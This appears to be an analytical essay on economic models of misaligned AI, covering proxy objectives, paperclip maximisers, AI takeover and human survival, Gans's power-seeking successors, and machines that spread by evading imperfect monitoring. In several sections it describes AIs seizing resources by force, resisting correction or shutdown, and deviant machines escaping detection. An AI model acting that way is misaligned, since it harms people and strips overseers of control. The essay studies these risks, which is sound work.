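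Growiec and Prettner mainly use their scenarios to ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. If AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, a planner with *θ* at 1.5 should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 0.28 per cent. With *θ* at 1, the planner would accept a chance of about 45 per cent. The results differ because utility has a ceiling when *θ* is above 1. People who already live well above subsistence are fairly close to that ceiling, so enormous wealth adds little to their utility, while extinction takes away everything they have. When *θ* is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer the higher value and say that their results are extremely sensitive to *θ*.

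### Valuing too few things, or too many

An AI that wants only paperclips is an extreme case. Growiec and Prettner also consider AIs whose goals are nearly right.

In the "too narrow" case, human consumption has two parts, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and the AI's goal includes only *C*₁. The missing part could be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. Providing it uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI cuts it to the minimum, which is usually zero. Here, unlike in the paperclip problem, the loss does follow from the AI's choice, though only because the model has already given it full control and no reason to care about *C*₂. (Their notation adds the two parts together, which can't be taken literally, since no amount of extra food makes up for having no oxygen.)

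People might survive for some time if the AI can't yet produce *C*₁ without also producing *C*₂, just as a farm can't yet grow wheat without leaving the air breathable. They would live until the AI discovered how to separate the two. In the meantime, consumption would rise quickly, and an observer would probably conclude that the AI's goals were fine.

In the "too wide" case, the AI values everything that people want plus something that kills them. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of bacteria that help produce energy but are deadly to humans, and a blissful, addictive new drug. Again, people may do very well until the harmful good arrives.

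Even if an AI valued the right goods, there would still be the question of how to divide them. An AI that maximised total consumption would have no reason to prevent one person from getting nearly all of it. An AI that maximised average well-being would have a reason to keep the population small, and Growiec and Prettner note that its methods could range from birth control to killing.

### When an incomplete target does harm

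In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it is harmful to pursue an objective that omits something a person values. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of these features, where *J* < *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

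One of their examples is a system that ranks posts on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they want the highest total of the four scores. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the system to maximise those two.

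Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until it reaches its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. The system continues past this point because it can still raise revenue and engagement by taking more from diversity and well-being. If scores can't fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the system's target, revenue plus engagement, has risen from 2 to 14.1.

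Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one of those features were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes, so it wouldn't have settled.

That might not be a disaster, since the minimum could be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it would be a disaster. For any level of well-being, however low, and any incomplete proxy, the robot will eventually push the person below that level, provided that at least one neglected feature can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of well-being, the feasible states at least that good form a "compact" set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to something impossible or worse than that level.

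The condition can fail. If a person would always accept one more paperclip in exchange for one less litre of water, and each takes the same resources to make, the robot can swap water for paperclips for ever without making her worse off. Hardly anybody has preferences like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is enough, with some technical assumptions, if the benefit each feature gives per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero as the amount of that feature grows. This is close to diminishing marginal utility in economics. Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, illustrate the idea with an office worker who wants about five paperclips, after which more clips only cost money and take up drawer space. They propose giving an AI a database of behaviours with a limit on how often it should repeat each one, so that it would stop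 making clips when they stopped being useful. Somebody would need to set sensible limits for a great many behaviours, though.

The theorem applies to the long run, when the robot has pushed its target as far as it can and nobody has stepped in. In the website example, the incomplete target did a lot of good before it did any harm, which may be why people find such targets useful. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, mentions doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings and a complaint that the conditions were not very transparent.

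### Three possible remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then propose ways to prevent the harm, each of which requires something that may be hard to get.

The robot could leave every feature outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain for the person. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, and it might achieve nothing. For example, if the ranking system has to keep diversity and well-being at 7, no attention is left to raise revenue and engagement above 1.

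Alternatively, people could check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough, because a wasteful robot could wreck something valuable for a tiny gain in its proxy before anyone reacted. If people must prepare for the worst possible robot, the best they can do is switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from a neglected feature only to benefit the proxy. People can then choose a proxy made up of the features that currently do the most good for the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at first. The designers stop when all four scores reach 5, and nobody is worse off at any stage. For this to work, people have to know what matters most to them at each moment, and the robot has to change the world slowly enough for them to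 keep up and let them change its proxy.

The two methods can also be combined. At each step, the target contains only the feature that does the most good for its resources and the one that does the least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. On the website, it might first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement and reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible outcome, but it requires the demanding assumptions behind both methods.

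In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, people lose the power to interfere when the AI takes over, so they can't use any remedy that depends on changing its target. If Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right that a target needs regular correction, it matters a great deal whether the AI will accept corrections, even if its original goal was good.

### What a little concern would buy

So far the AI has given no weight at all to what the proxy leaves out. But suppose a paperclip AI cares about people slightly, and has 100 units of output to divide between paperclips and goods for people. Let its score be

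0.99 × ln(paperclips) + 0.01 × ln(goods for people).

With logarithmic utility, the AI divides its output in proportion to the weights, so it makes 99 units of paperclips and gives people 1 unit. If it takes 5 units to keep humanity alive, everybody dies, even though the AI cares about them and gives them some of its output. If it also reinvests 94 per cent of output, as in the growth example, it has only about 6 units to divide, and people get about 0.06. The amount they get would grow with the economy and reach 5 units after about sixteen years, but they would starve before then.

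An AI with linear utility may produce nothing for people even if it places some value on goods for them. If its score is 0.99 × paperclips + 0.01 × goods for people, it does better by using each unit of resources for paperclips, unless a unit of goods for people takes less than 1/99 of the resources needed for a paperclip.

An AI with the same 1 per cent weight could also treat people quite well. Suppose it understands that they need 5 units to survive and applies the logarithm only to what they get beyond that. It will then set aside the 5 units and give people 1 per cent of the remaining 95, for a total of 5.95. How well people fare therefore depends on both how much the AI cares about them and what it thinks they need.

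### Would an AI spare a billionth of what it has?

AI researchers disagree about whether an AI that took over would leave people even a small share. In the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. He starts from his colleague Yudkowsky's line that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. The sun has far more energy than the Earth, but Soares says the AI can take both, and the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy. He adds that people might build a competing superintelligence, and that getting rid of them could be easier than watching them for ever.

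He also considered whether people could survive by being useful. Horses became much less common once there were cars, and most of those that remain are kept because some people like them. A capable enough AI could take its human trading partners apart and use the material to build better ones.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment under the post that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which hardly matters to an AI that plans to use a large part of the universe. With so little to gain, the AI would spare people if it had even a very slight preference for keeping them alive, though a very slight preference against them could be enough for it to kill them. A trillionth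 of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that humanity would spend far more than that on all sorts of minor concerns, including treating fictional characters well. He thought that an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and found it hard to be confident that none of them would favour people.

How much an AI gives up by waiting a month depends on how it values the future. If it cares about the total number of paperclips over ten billion years, it loses about one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range. But in the growth example, where the economy grows by 28 per cent a year, an AI that starts a month late has about 2.3 per cent fewer paperclips at every later date. An AI that discounts the future would need to care about people much more before it accepted that loss. Christiano listed a high discount rate among the reasons an AI might not be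 willing to wait.

Whether people stay protected also depends on the shape of the AI's utility function. With logarithmic utility, giving up a billionth of its paperclips lowers the AI's utility by about a billionth of a unit, however many paperclips it has. A fixed weight on human survival that is large enough to protect people at first will therefore keep protecting them as the AI gets richer. With linear utility, that weight may stop being enough, because of what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

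Soares accepted part of this, and thought it moderately likely that the AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he didn't expect that to save anyone, because the AI might prefer an improved copy to actual people. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and would then preserve something very different from the nature we have. Soares thought that getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. Christiano's argument depends on some kind of concern arising by accident or as a side effect of training, and Soares thought the right kind was unlikely to arise that way.

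Neither had measurements to settle this, and their probabilities are personal judgements. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, which he thought was high enough to be unacceptable. Soares said he had not thought much about exactly what would happen to people, because he was mainly concerned about humanity losing its long-term future. Another commenter estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people and a one in three chance of killing everyone, but later added that both now seemed notably less likely.

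Christiano doubted that complete indifference was the most likely reason for people to die. He worried more about a war between AI systems, in which expanding a few days sooner could decide which of them got most of the resources, and about weaker AIs that might need to kill people, or threaten to, to take control at all. In both situations the AI is still fighting for control, and the food, land and electricity that keep people alive could be a large part of the resources it has for that fight.

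## When a maximiser would still have to serve buyers

A paperclip maximiser has to buy its wire until it is strong enough to take it. It doesn't care whether anyone uses its paperclips, but it can sell them to pay for more wire, so human demand can matter to it as a source of income.

### How many clips would it sell?

Suppose that people will buy *q* clips a week if the price is

*p* = 1 − *q*/1000 dollars,

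so a seller can sell 100 clips at 0.90 each or 900 at 0.10. Each clip costs 0.20 to make. An ordinary firm wants the largest possible profit, which is

*q*(1 − *q*/1000) − 0.20*q* = 0.80*q* − *q*²/1000.

One more clip adds about 0.80 − *q*/500 dollars to profit. This falls to zero when *q* is 400, so the firm makes 400 clips and sells them for 0.60 dollars each. It takes in 240 dollars, spends 80 and keeps 160.

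Now suppose that an AI wants as many clips as possible to exist, whoever owns them. Leftover money is no use to it, so it spends all its revenue on making clips, and each dollar pays for five. (Assume that the wire merchant gives it a week's credit.) The number of clips it makes is

5 × *q*(1 − *q*/1000),

which is largest when revenue is largest. One more sale adds about 1 − *q*/500 dollars to revenue, and this falls to zero when *q* is 500. The AI therefore sells 500 clips at 0.50, takes in 250 dollars and makes 1,250 clips. Customers take 500 of them, and the other 750 stay in a warehouse.

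Unlike the firm, the AI will spend all its money on clips anyway, and a clip in a customer's drawer counts toward its goal as much as one in the warehouse. It therefore gains from any sale that raises its total revenue, even if the increase is less than the cost of making the clip.

If the AI counts only the clips it keeps, each sale does subtract a clip from its total. It keeps 5 × revenue − *q* clips, which equals the firm's profit divided by 0.20. It therefore sells 400 clips, as the firm does, and uses the profit of 160 dollars to make 800 more clips for itself.

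| | Ordinary firm | AI that counts every clip | AI that counts only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Clips sold | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Revenue | $240 | $250 | $240 |
| Clips made | 400 | 1,250 | 1,200 |
| Clips unsold | 0 | 750 | 800 |
| Money left over | $160 | $0 | $0 |

Customers do best with the AI that counts every clip, because they get more clips at a lower price. The difference between what the clips are worth to them and what they pay rises from $80 to $125.

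Most of the clips this AI makes serve nobody, but the number it makes still depends on human demand. If half as many people wanted clips at each price, it would take in 125 dollars and make 625 clips. If nobody wanted any, it would make none. The number also depends on the AI having few competitors. If rivals offered clips at 0.20, the AI would have to match that price, and each sale would pay for only one clip, leaving no extra clips to store in the warehouse.

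The example covers a single week and a single product. An AI that planned further ahead would spend some of its revenue on machines instead of clips. It would also sell whatever earned the most, which probably wouldn't be paperclips. People might know it as an excellent accountancy firm, even though it used its earnings to stockpile paperclips.

### What would end its need for customers

A paperclip maximiser needs customers because it has to buy what it uses with money that people pay it. It could stop needing customers if it owned everything it used, if its suppliers were machines that needed nothing from people, or if it could take what it needed by force.

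An AI that owned only some of its inputs would still need customers. Suppose each clip takes 0.15 dollars of wire and 0.05 dollars of electricity. If the AI acquires an iron mine and a wire works that run without outside help, it has to pay only for electricity, and the 250 dollars from its customers will cover 5,000 clips. Customers are now more useful to it, because each dollar makes more clips. They stop being useful only when the AI also has its own power stations, can repair and replace its machines, and has no taxes or rent to pay.

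The law would make it hard for a maximiser to own property. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions for economists, notes that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that let people and firms make contracts and go to court. Legislators could give agents legal personhood, as they did with corporations, but would then have to create rules for agents to hold assets in their own names. For now, an AI that wanted a mine would need a person or company to own it for the AI, and that owner could take the mine back. The AI systems that have run small shops in trials were also managing other people's property.

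If the AI buys its electricity from another machine, whether it must still serve human buyers depends on what that machine accepts as payment. A power company that pays dividends to human shareholders wants dollars because the shareholders want to spend them. A power company whose only aim is to build more power stations might accept steel. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) found that AI agents in simulated environments, where they needed energy to keep operating, produced and exchanged resources without explicit economic instructions. This is some evidence that machines can trade with each other, but not that they could mine, smelt and generate electricity without people, since the researchers supplied the environment. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised economists over the separate question of whether a whole economy could grow in this way.

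An AI that could take resources by force would not need to own them or trade for them, but it would have to be stronger than the owners and anyone who came to help them. It could also use money from customers to build that strength. The 250 dollars that would buy 1,250 clips could instead pay for the first steps towards no longer needing income from sales.

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) shows this change. At first the player sets a price per clip, starting at 25 cents, watches public demand and unsold stock, and spends dollars on marketing and wire. Later, price and public demand no longer matter. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and the player spends clips on new equipment, including 100 quadrillion for a self-copying space probe. Because Lantz wrote the rules, the game illustrates how a maximiser might stop needing customers but is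 not evidence that a real one could.

### Gans's jungle, where power replaces price

Most economic models assume that people get things by trading. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2017), instead uses the "jungle" model that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2007. It ranks people by strength and lets anyone take everything that a weaker person has. There are no prices, using strength uses up no resources, and the weak can't join forces.

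Gans adds an AI that starts with no resources and turns whatever it gets into paperclips. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. He omits the proof as trivial. He then asks how the AI would come to meet these two conditions, which require different skills.

The resources a paperclip AI wants depend on its skill at making clips. With present technology a paperclip maker has no use for a forest, so even an all-powerful one would leave the trees alone. To want everything, the AI has to learn to make clips from almost anything. Learning this uses up resources, and in Gans's model the AI keeps investing in research until spending one more unit of resources makes only one more unit usable.

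The other is skill at gaining power, which also uses up resources. Suppose that 100 people, ranked by strength, each have 10 tonnes of steel, and that the AI must use 4 tonnes to become strong enough to rob each further person. It gains 6 tonnes each time, so it robs all 100 and finishes with 600 tonnes. Now suppose that the amount it must use rises as its victims get stronger, from 0.2 tonnes for the first person to 0.4 for the second, 0.6 for the third and so on. Robbing the fiftieth person then uses 10 tonnes, which is all he has, so the AI stops there and the stronger half keep their steel. Gans proves that the AI takes everything if, at every level of strength, the next person's holdings exceed the extra resources needed to overpower them.

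The AI also has to take each step using only the resources it already has. An AI with no steel can't use 4 tonnes to rob its first victim, so in Gans's model the first step must require no resources. He notes that philosophers usually explain this first step by having the AI persuade people or trade services with them, which is what the maximiser with the price list does.

### Would it build a successor that could rob it?

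Gans thinks it is too simple to treat power as something an AI can buy like any other input, as we have so far, because becoming powerful involves learning, and an AI that learns has to improve itself. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI is then in the same position as the engineer who switched it on. It can safely create a specialist in turning wood into metal, because that specialist has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. But a specialist in seizing buildings would want power rather than paperclips, it would be stronger than its creator, and the first resources within its reach would be its creator's. The paperclip AI won't create one, because it would rather keep making a modest number of clips than end up with none.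 The wood specialist won't create one either, for the same reason.

In this model the AI can never take anything by force, so it has to get all its resources through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that a paperclip AI can't make humans worse off. If he's right, the example with the price list describes the AI's whole future, not just its early days.

That conclusion is too strong even if the AI never steals, because trade benefits the people who take part in it but can hurt others. An AI that buys enough wire for 1,250 clips, when the firm bought enough for 400, may raise the price of steel for builders who never dealt with it. If it grows rich enough, it could legally outbid poor people for electricity or land.

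Gans (2018) identifies the weakest point of his own argument in *AI and the paperclip problem*, where he writes that his optimism rests on AIs having to rewrite themselves in order to improve. If a single AI can learn to gain power while remaining committed to its original goal, it has no successor that could threaten it, and the apocalypse is possible again. His optimism also rests on keeping skill at selling paperclips separate from skill at gaining power. That looks difficult, because an AI that gets better at persuading office managers to buy paperclips presumably also gets better at persuading a guard to open a door. Gans himself counts innovative ways of trading for resources among the means of gaining power.

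In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a post on the blog Digitopoly, Gans wrote that an AI would have to be 100 per cent sure of keeping control before switching on a power-seeking AI. A maximiser would accept much worse odds. Suppose it expects to make a million clips by trading, a trillion with the help of an obedient power-seeking AI, and none if that AI turns on it. Switching that AI on is then worthwhile if the chance of obedience is better than one in a million. Gans's proof avoids this problem because in his model the power-seeking AI always takes everything.

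The paperclip AI might also build a successor that shares its goal. People can't write down everything they value, but "as many paperclips as possible" is short. Gans considers a power-seeking AI whose goal is to hand resources over to its creator. He argues that, like the AI that wants only a million clips, it would never be sure it had finished, so it would keep gathering power and resist being switched off. But if both AIs simply want clips to exist, the creator loses nothing when its successor takes the wire and makes the clips itself. An AI that wants clips in its own collection has more reason to worry, because even an exact copy would want them in a different collection. In either case, the creator would need to be confident that it had copied the goal correctly. *Universal Paperclips* includes the risk of a bad copy, with a running count of probes lost to "value drift" and battles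 against them.

Gans called the argument preliminary in 2017, and the journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2026. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib objects to the more general assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves, and argues that their incentives are more complicated. Even if both arguments are right, a person could still build an AI to gain power, which Gans considers the greater risk. Once such an AI might exist, staying weak is no longer the safe choice for a paperclip AI.

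### What happens when machines make machines

A maximiser that can't use force has to please its customers, but they may not notice everything it does. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market in which no machine takes anything and people can unplug any machine they like, yet production can still gradually stop serving people altogether.

Each machine in the model consists of hardware and software. A firm chooses how much electricity to give the machine, and the software determines how much of the output goes into new machines, with the rest going to consumers. Every new machine gets a copy of the software that built it. People own the firms and all the electricity, which is in fixed supply.

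In a made-up economy with 100 units of electricity, a machine that receives *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output and then wears out. With 100 machines, each receives one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one to replace itself and one for consumers. Consumers therefore get 100 goods, the most this economy can keep supplying. A copying error then creates a machine whose software makes two new machines and no consumer goods. The machine has no plan, but it leaves two descendants while each of the others leaves one.

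If everybody can read a machine's software, prices can stop a deviant machine from spreading. When a consumer good, a normal machine and a unit of electricity each cost a dollar, a firm running a normal machine spends two dollars, earns two dollars and breaks even. Buyers pay nothing for the deviant machine's copies, so a firm that ran it would have an electricity bill and no revenue. The firm therefore leaves it unplugged, and it makes no copies. This works even if no one cares about the human race, as long as firms dislike losing money. But if buyers paid a dollar for every kind of machine, firms would be content to run the deviant one, and it would spread. Ely and Szentes show that, when software is transparent, some market-clearing prices can keep deviant machines from spreading, but not that all such prices will.

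If nobody can read the software, all machines have the same price and receive the same electricity. The deviants double every generation, while the normal machines only replace themselves. As machines multiply, there is less electricity for each. The process can settle only when there are 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity. Each then produces exactly one replacement and nothing else, so consumers get nothing. Consumers still own the electricity, but electricity and machines both have a price of zero, so the national accounts would not show a boom in investment.

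The most practically important result concerns the cases in between. Suppose buyers have an instrument that measures how many copies a machine has made, with errors of up to 0.1 in either direction. Large errors are rarer than small ones, and the figures below assume that the probability falls linearly to zero at 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1. Buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine with a higher reading.

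Software that makes 1.05 copies on average exceeds the limit 12.5 per cent of the time. Its numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, in each generation, so it dies out. Software that makes 1.01 copies exceeds the limit only 0.5 per cent of the time. Its numbers grow by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. A smaller deviation will still get past a more accurate instrument. Ely and Szentes prove that, however slight the imperfection, the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines.

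### How far to trust that result

The theorem doesn't determine how long any of this would take. In the example, the software that makes 1.01 copies needs about 140 generations to double its share. If the instrument were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading deviant that could survive the same harsh treatment would need about 14,000. With a new generation of machines every month, the doubling time would rise from about twelve years to more than a thousand, which would give people time to do a lot about it.

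The proof also requires errors to become steadily rarer as they get larger. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, software that makes 1.01 copies would exceed the limit 5 per cent of the time, its numbers would shrink by about 4 per cent a generation, and buyers could contain it. The assumption is fair, since real instruments usually make large errors less often than small ones, but a result about "the slightest" imperfection shouldn't depend so much on how the errors are distributed.

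A more serious problem with the model is that its buyers look at one reading per machine and keep no records. A surplus of 1 per cent is invisible in a single reading, but it would be obvious in the average of a thousand readings from machines with the same software. These machines copy their software exactly, so buyers who knew which machine had built which could pool the readings. Car makers use this method to find faults that no single driver could detect.

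Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes. Costs might rise as machines multiplied, making further reproduction harder. Owners might also offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying the deviants they detect. Better contracts would work on a machine with goals, such as a paperclip maximiser, which might behave well in exchange for wire. They wouldn't help with copying errors, because the deviant machines in the model don't respond to offers. The post also proposes letting deviants reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of humans.

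The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt the comparison with natural selection. They argue in *The Selfish Machine* that intelligent people oversee how AI systems evolve and can select for traits such as docility and obedience, so even intense market competition need not favour selfish machines. They accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. But the people in Ely and Szentes's model are also selecting machines. They would reject every deviant if they could, but unlike a dog breeder, who can see which puppies bite, they can't tell which machines are deviant.

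### Paying the right machines

A newer model combines the two things that keep machines serving people here, dependence on human support and people's ability to tell which machines deserve it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider families of AI systems that share software and compete for computing power. A system can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people or put everything into making more of itself. In each training cycle, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits the whole family at once with probability *p*. The probability that people then help to restore a system is *s* if it served them and 1 − *s* if it didn't.

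If people offer no other reward, the share of a family's activity that selection favours spending on people is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*/*r*),

or zero if this is negative, and it can't exceed one. Here *r* is 2*s* − 1, which measures how well people aim their help, and *h* is the systems' ability to restore themselves as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. Serving people works like an insurance policy, which is worth more when shocks are common and less when the premium is high. The other terms reduce its value because some help goes to systems that did nothing to earn it, and because a system that can rescue itself has less need of insurance.

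Let *p* be 0.02 and *c* be 0.04. If people never make mistakes and the systems can't restore themselves, the systems devote half of their activity to serving people. If the systems can restore themselves 30 per cent as well as people can, this share falls to about a fifth. At 51 per cent it reaches zero, so the family stops serving people when it is still far from able to do without them. Mistakes also reduce service. Even if the systems can't restore themselves, people have to reward the right ones about three quarters of the time to get any service at all.

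People's prospects are much better if they also pay in normal times, as customers do. Selection favours serving people all the time when the extra payment a system can expect for doing so covers its cost. If people identify the right systems 90 per cent of the time, the reward must be at least 1.25 times the cost, which is a modest price for buyers who are getting something they want.

The figures are invented, and Lo and Zhao simply assume that some AI activity helps people and the rest harms them. They also find that selection can favour AI that serves people too little for them to survive. Their most useful addition to the earlier models is to ask why people would keep checking. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits of well-behaved AI, each person is better off leaving the work to somebody else. When fewer people check, the systems gain less by behaving well, which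 makes checking even less worthwhile. A paperclip buyer will notice bent clips because she has to use them, but she has very little reason to find out how many copies of itself the machine made that week.

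## Whether an economy can grow without human buyers

A common objection to stories about runaway automated production is that the firms would go bankrupt. If machines did all the work, people would earn no wages, and the firms would lose their customers. In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, Ralph Mao (2025) mentions a well-known version, the union leader Walter Reuther's quip to Henry Ford that robots don't buy cars. If the objection is right, production can't drift far from what people want, because it would stop without enough human buyers.

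### What the national accounts allow

Subtracting a country's imports from its final demand gives its output, or gross domestic product (GDP):

*Y* = *C* + *I* + *G* + *NX*.

*C*, *I* and *G* are consumption, investment and government spending, as before, and *NX* is exports minus imports. For the world as a whole, *NX* is zero.

The equation is an identity, true because of how statisticians define the terms, so it doesn't require consumption to be large. An economy with an output of 100 could use 60 for consumption, 20 for investment and 20 for government, or 5, 90 and 5.

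The identity holds in a slump too. If a carmaker builds 100 cars and sells 40, the other 60 count as investment in inventories, so the two sides still match. The carmaker will probably build fewer cars next year, but the identity doesn't predict that because it only classifies what firms have already made. Nor does it show whether firms would keep producing when consumption is low.

Mao thinks an economy might be able to grow without human buyers. Investment and government spending have driven long booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China. These booms all ended, in his view because investment stopped earning a return. He thinks consumers mattered only because people were the source of new productivity. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by moving people around. If AI systems took over inventing things and spreading inventions between industries, firms could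 keep earning returns by selling to each other. Mao has no model or data to support this account of past booms, so it is best read as a conjecture.

### Machines that make machines

Suppose 100 machines can mine, smelt and assemble enough in a year to replace any that wear out and bring the total to 110. If people take none, the stock grows by 10 per cent. If people take five and turn them into food and houses, 105 are left and growth is 5 per cent. If they take ten, there is no growth, so human consumption slows this economy rather than keeping it going.

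After 50 years without any human consumption, there would be about 11,700 machines. If people took five for every hundred machines each year, there would be about 1,150. These people would also be better off in the long run than people who took ten a year from the start, because their yearly share would pass ten after about fifteen years.

People might instead take five machines a year in total, however many existed. After 50 years there would be about 5,900 machines making about 590 more each year. People would still get five a year, but that would be less than 1 per cent of the new machines, even though nobody had taken anything from them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar "dual" economy. As long as AI systems respect human property, people and AIs could both build up capital while the human share of the total gradually vanished.

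The mathematician John von Neumann published a general version of this model in 1937. It has many goods and many production processes. Each process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and delivers fixed amounts of others one period later, and doubling its inputs doubles its outputs. The problem is to decide how much of each process to run so that, for every good,

output ≥ *ρ* × input,

with the growth factor *ρ* as large as possible.

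Suppose an economy uses 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, and ends the year with 130 robots and 110 tonnes of steel. Twenty of the robots will have no steel to work with, so the economy can expand by only 10 per cent. It would grow faster if it moved some robots from making robots to making steel. If that gives it 120 of each, and no other arrangement does better, the largest possible *ρ* is 1.2. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the goods that grow most slowly are the bottlenecks. If the largest possible *ρ* is below 1, the economy shrinks even when all its output goes back into production.

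Whatever output is left after setting aside the next period's inputs can go to consumption. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, this remainder can be zero but not negative. Von Neumann counted workers' necessities as inputs, so a miner's bread enters the model just as a furnace's coal does. He assumed that everything beyond those necessities is reinvested. If a robot replaces the miner, the bread is no longer an input.

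The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had reached a similar conclusion a generation earlier. He argued that an economy could keep growing while consumption fell, if its industries expanded in the right proportions. In his most extreme example, machines replace every worker except one, who keeps the machinery running and producing more machines. Rosa Luxemburg objected in 1913 that capitalists would have no reason to keep building machines merely to build more machines.

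In the past, the supply of people limited economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would change if human-level AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour. Machines could then extract materials, make parts, assemble robots and build power plants, and the industrial base could double many times without running short of workers. Nobody has built such a system, and energy or some scarce material might limit growth next.

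Von Neumann's model shows that growth without consumption is physically possible if machines can reproduce everything they use. The model assumes reinvestment, so it doesn't answer Luxemburg's objection. A long period of machine-building also wouldn't prove that production was no longer tied to human demand. "Turnpike" theorems show that, under fairly general conditions, the best path for consumers stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of its length. A planner who cared only about people might therefore spend decades building machines first.

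### Why lost wages could reduce investment as well

A steelmaker in a market economy builds a second furnace because it expects to sell more steel, perhaps to a carmaker whose customers earn wages. If those customers lose their jobs, they stop buying cars, the carmaker cancels its order for new robots, and the steelmaker doesn't need the furnace. Consumption and investment fall together, even though the machines could produce more than ever.

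Alex Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked out when advanced AI would make an economy shrink. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment belonging to 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When somebody invents self-operating nets, the workers all move to coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. Then somebody invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

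In Imas's basic model, firms make only what people will buy, and output is

*Y* = baseline spending / (1 − *m*).

Baseline spending is what households spend regardless of income, and *m* is the average fraction they spend of each additional dollar of income. Before the advanced AI arrives, workers receive 60 per cent of income and spend 90 cents of each additional dollar, while owners receive 40 per cent and spend 20 cents. Weighting by income share gives an *m* of 0.62. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

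The AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5 per cent, and *m* drops to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 per cent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output is now 40/0.765, or about 52, a fall of nearly half.

Wages wouldn't have to fall nearly that far for output to decline. With baseline spending at 40, output falls once the workers' share is below about 57 per cent. But if cheap goods led people to raise their baseline spending above 80, output would grow even if wages disappeared. The result depends heavily on how soon people run out of things they want to buy.

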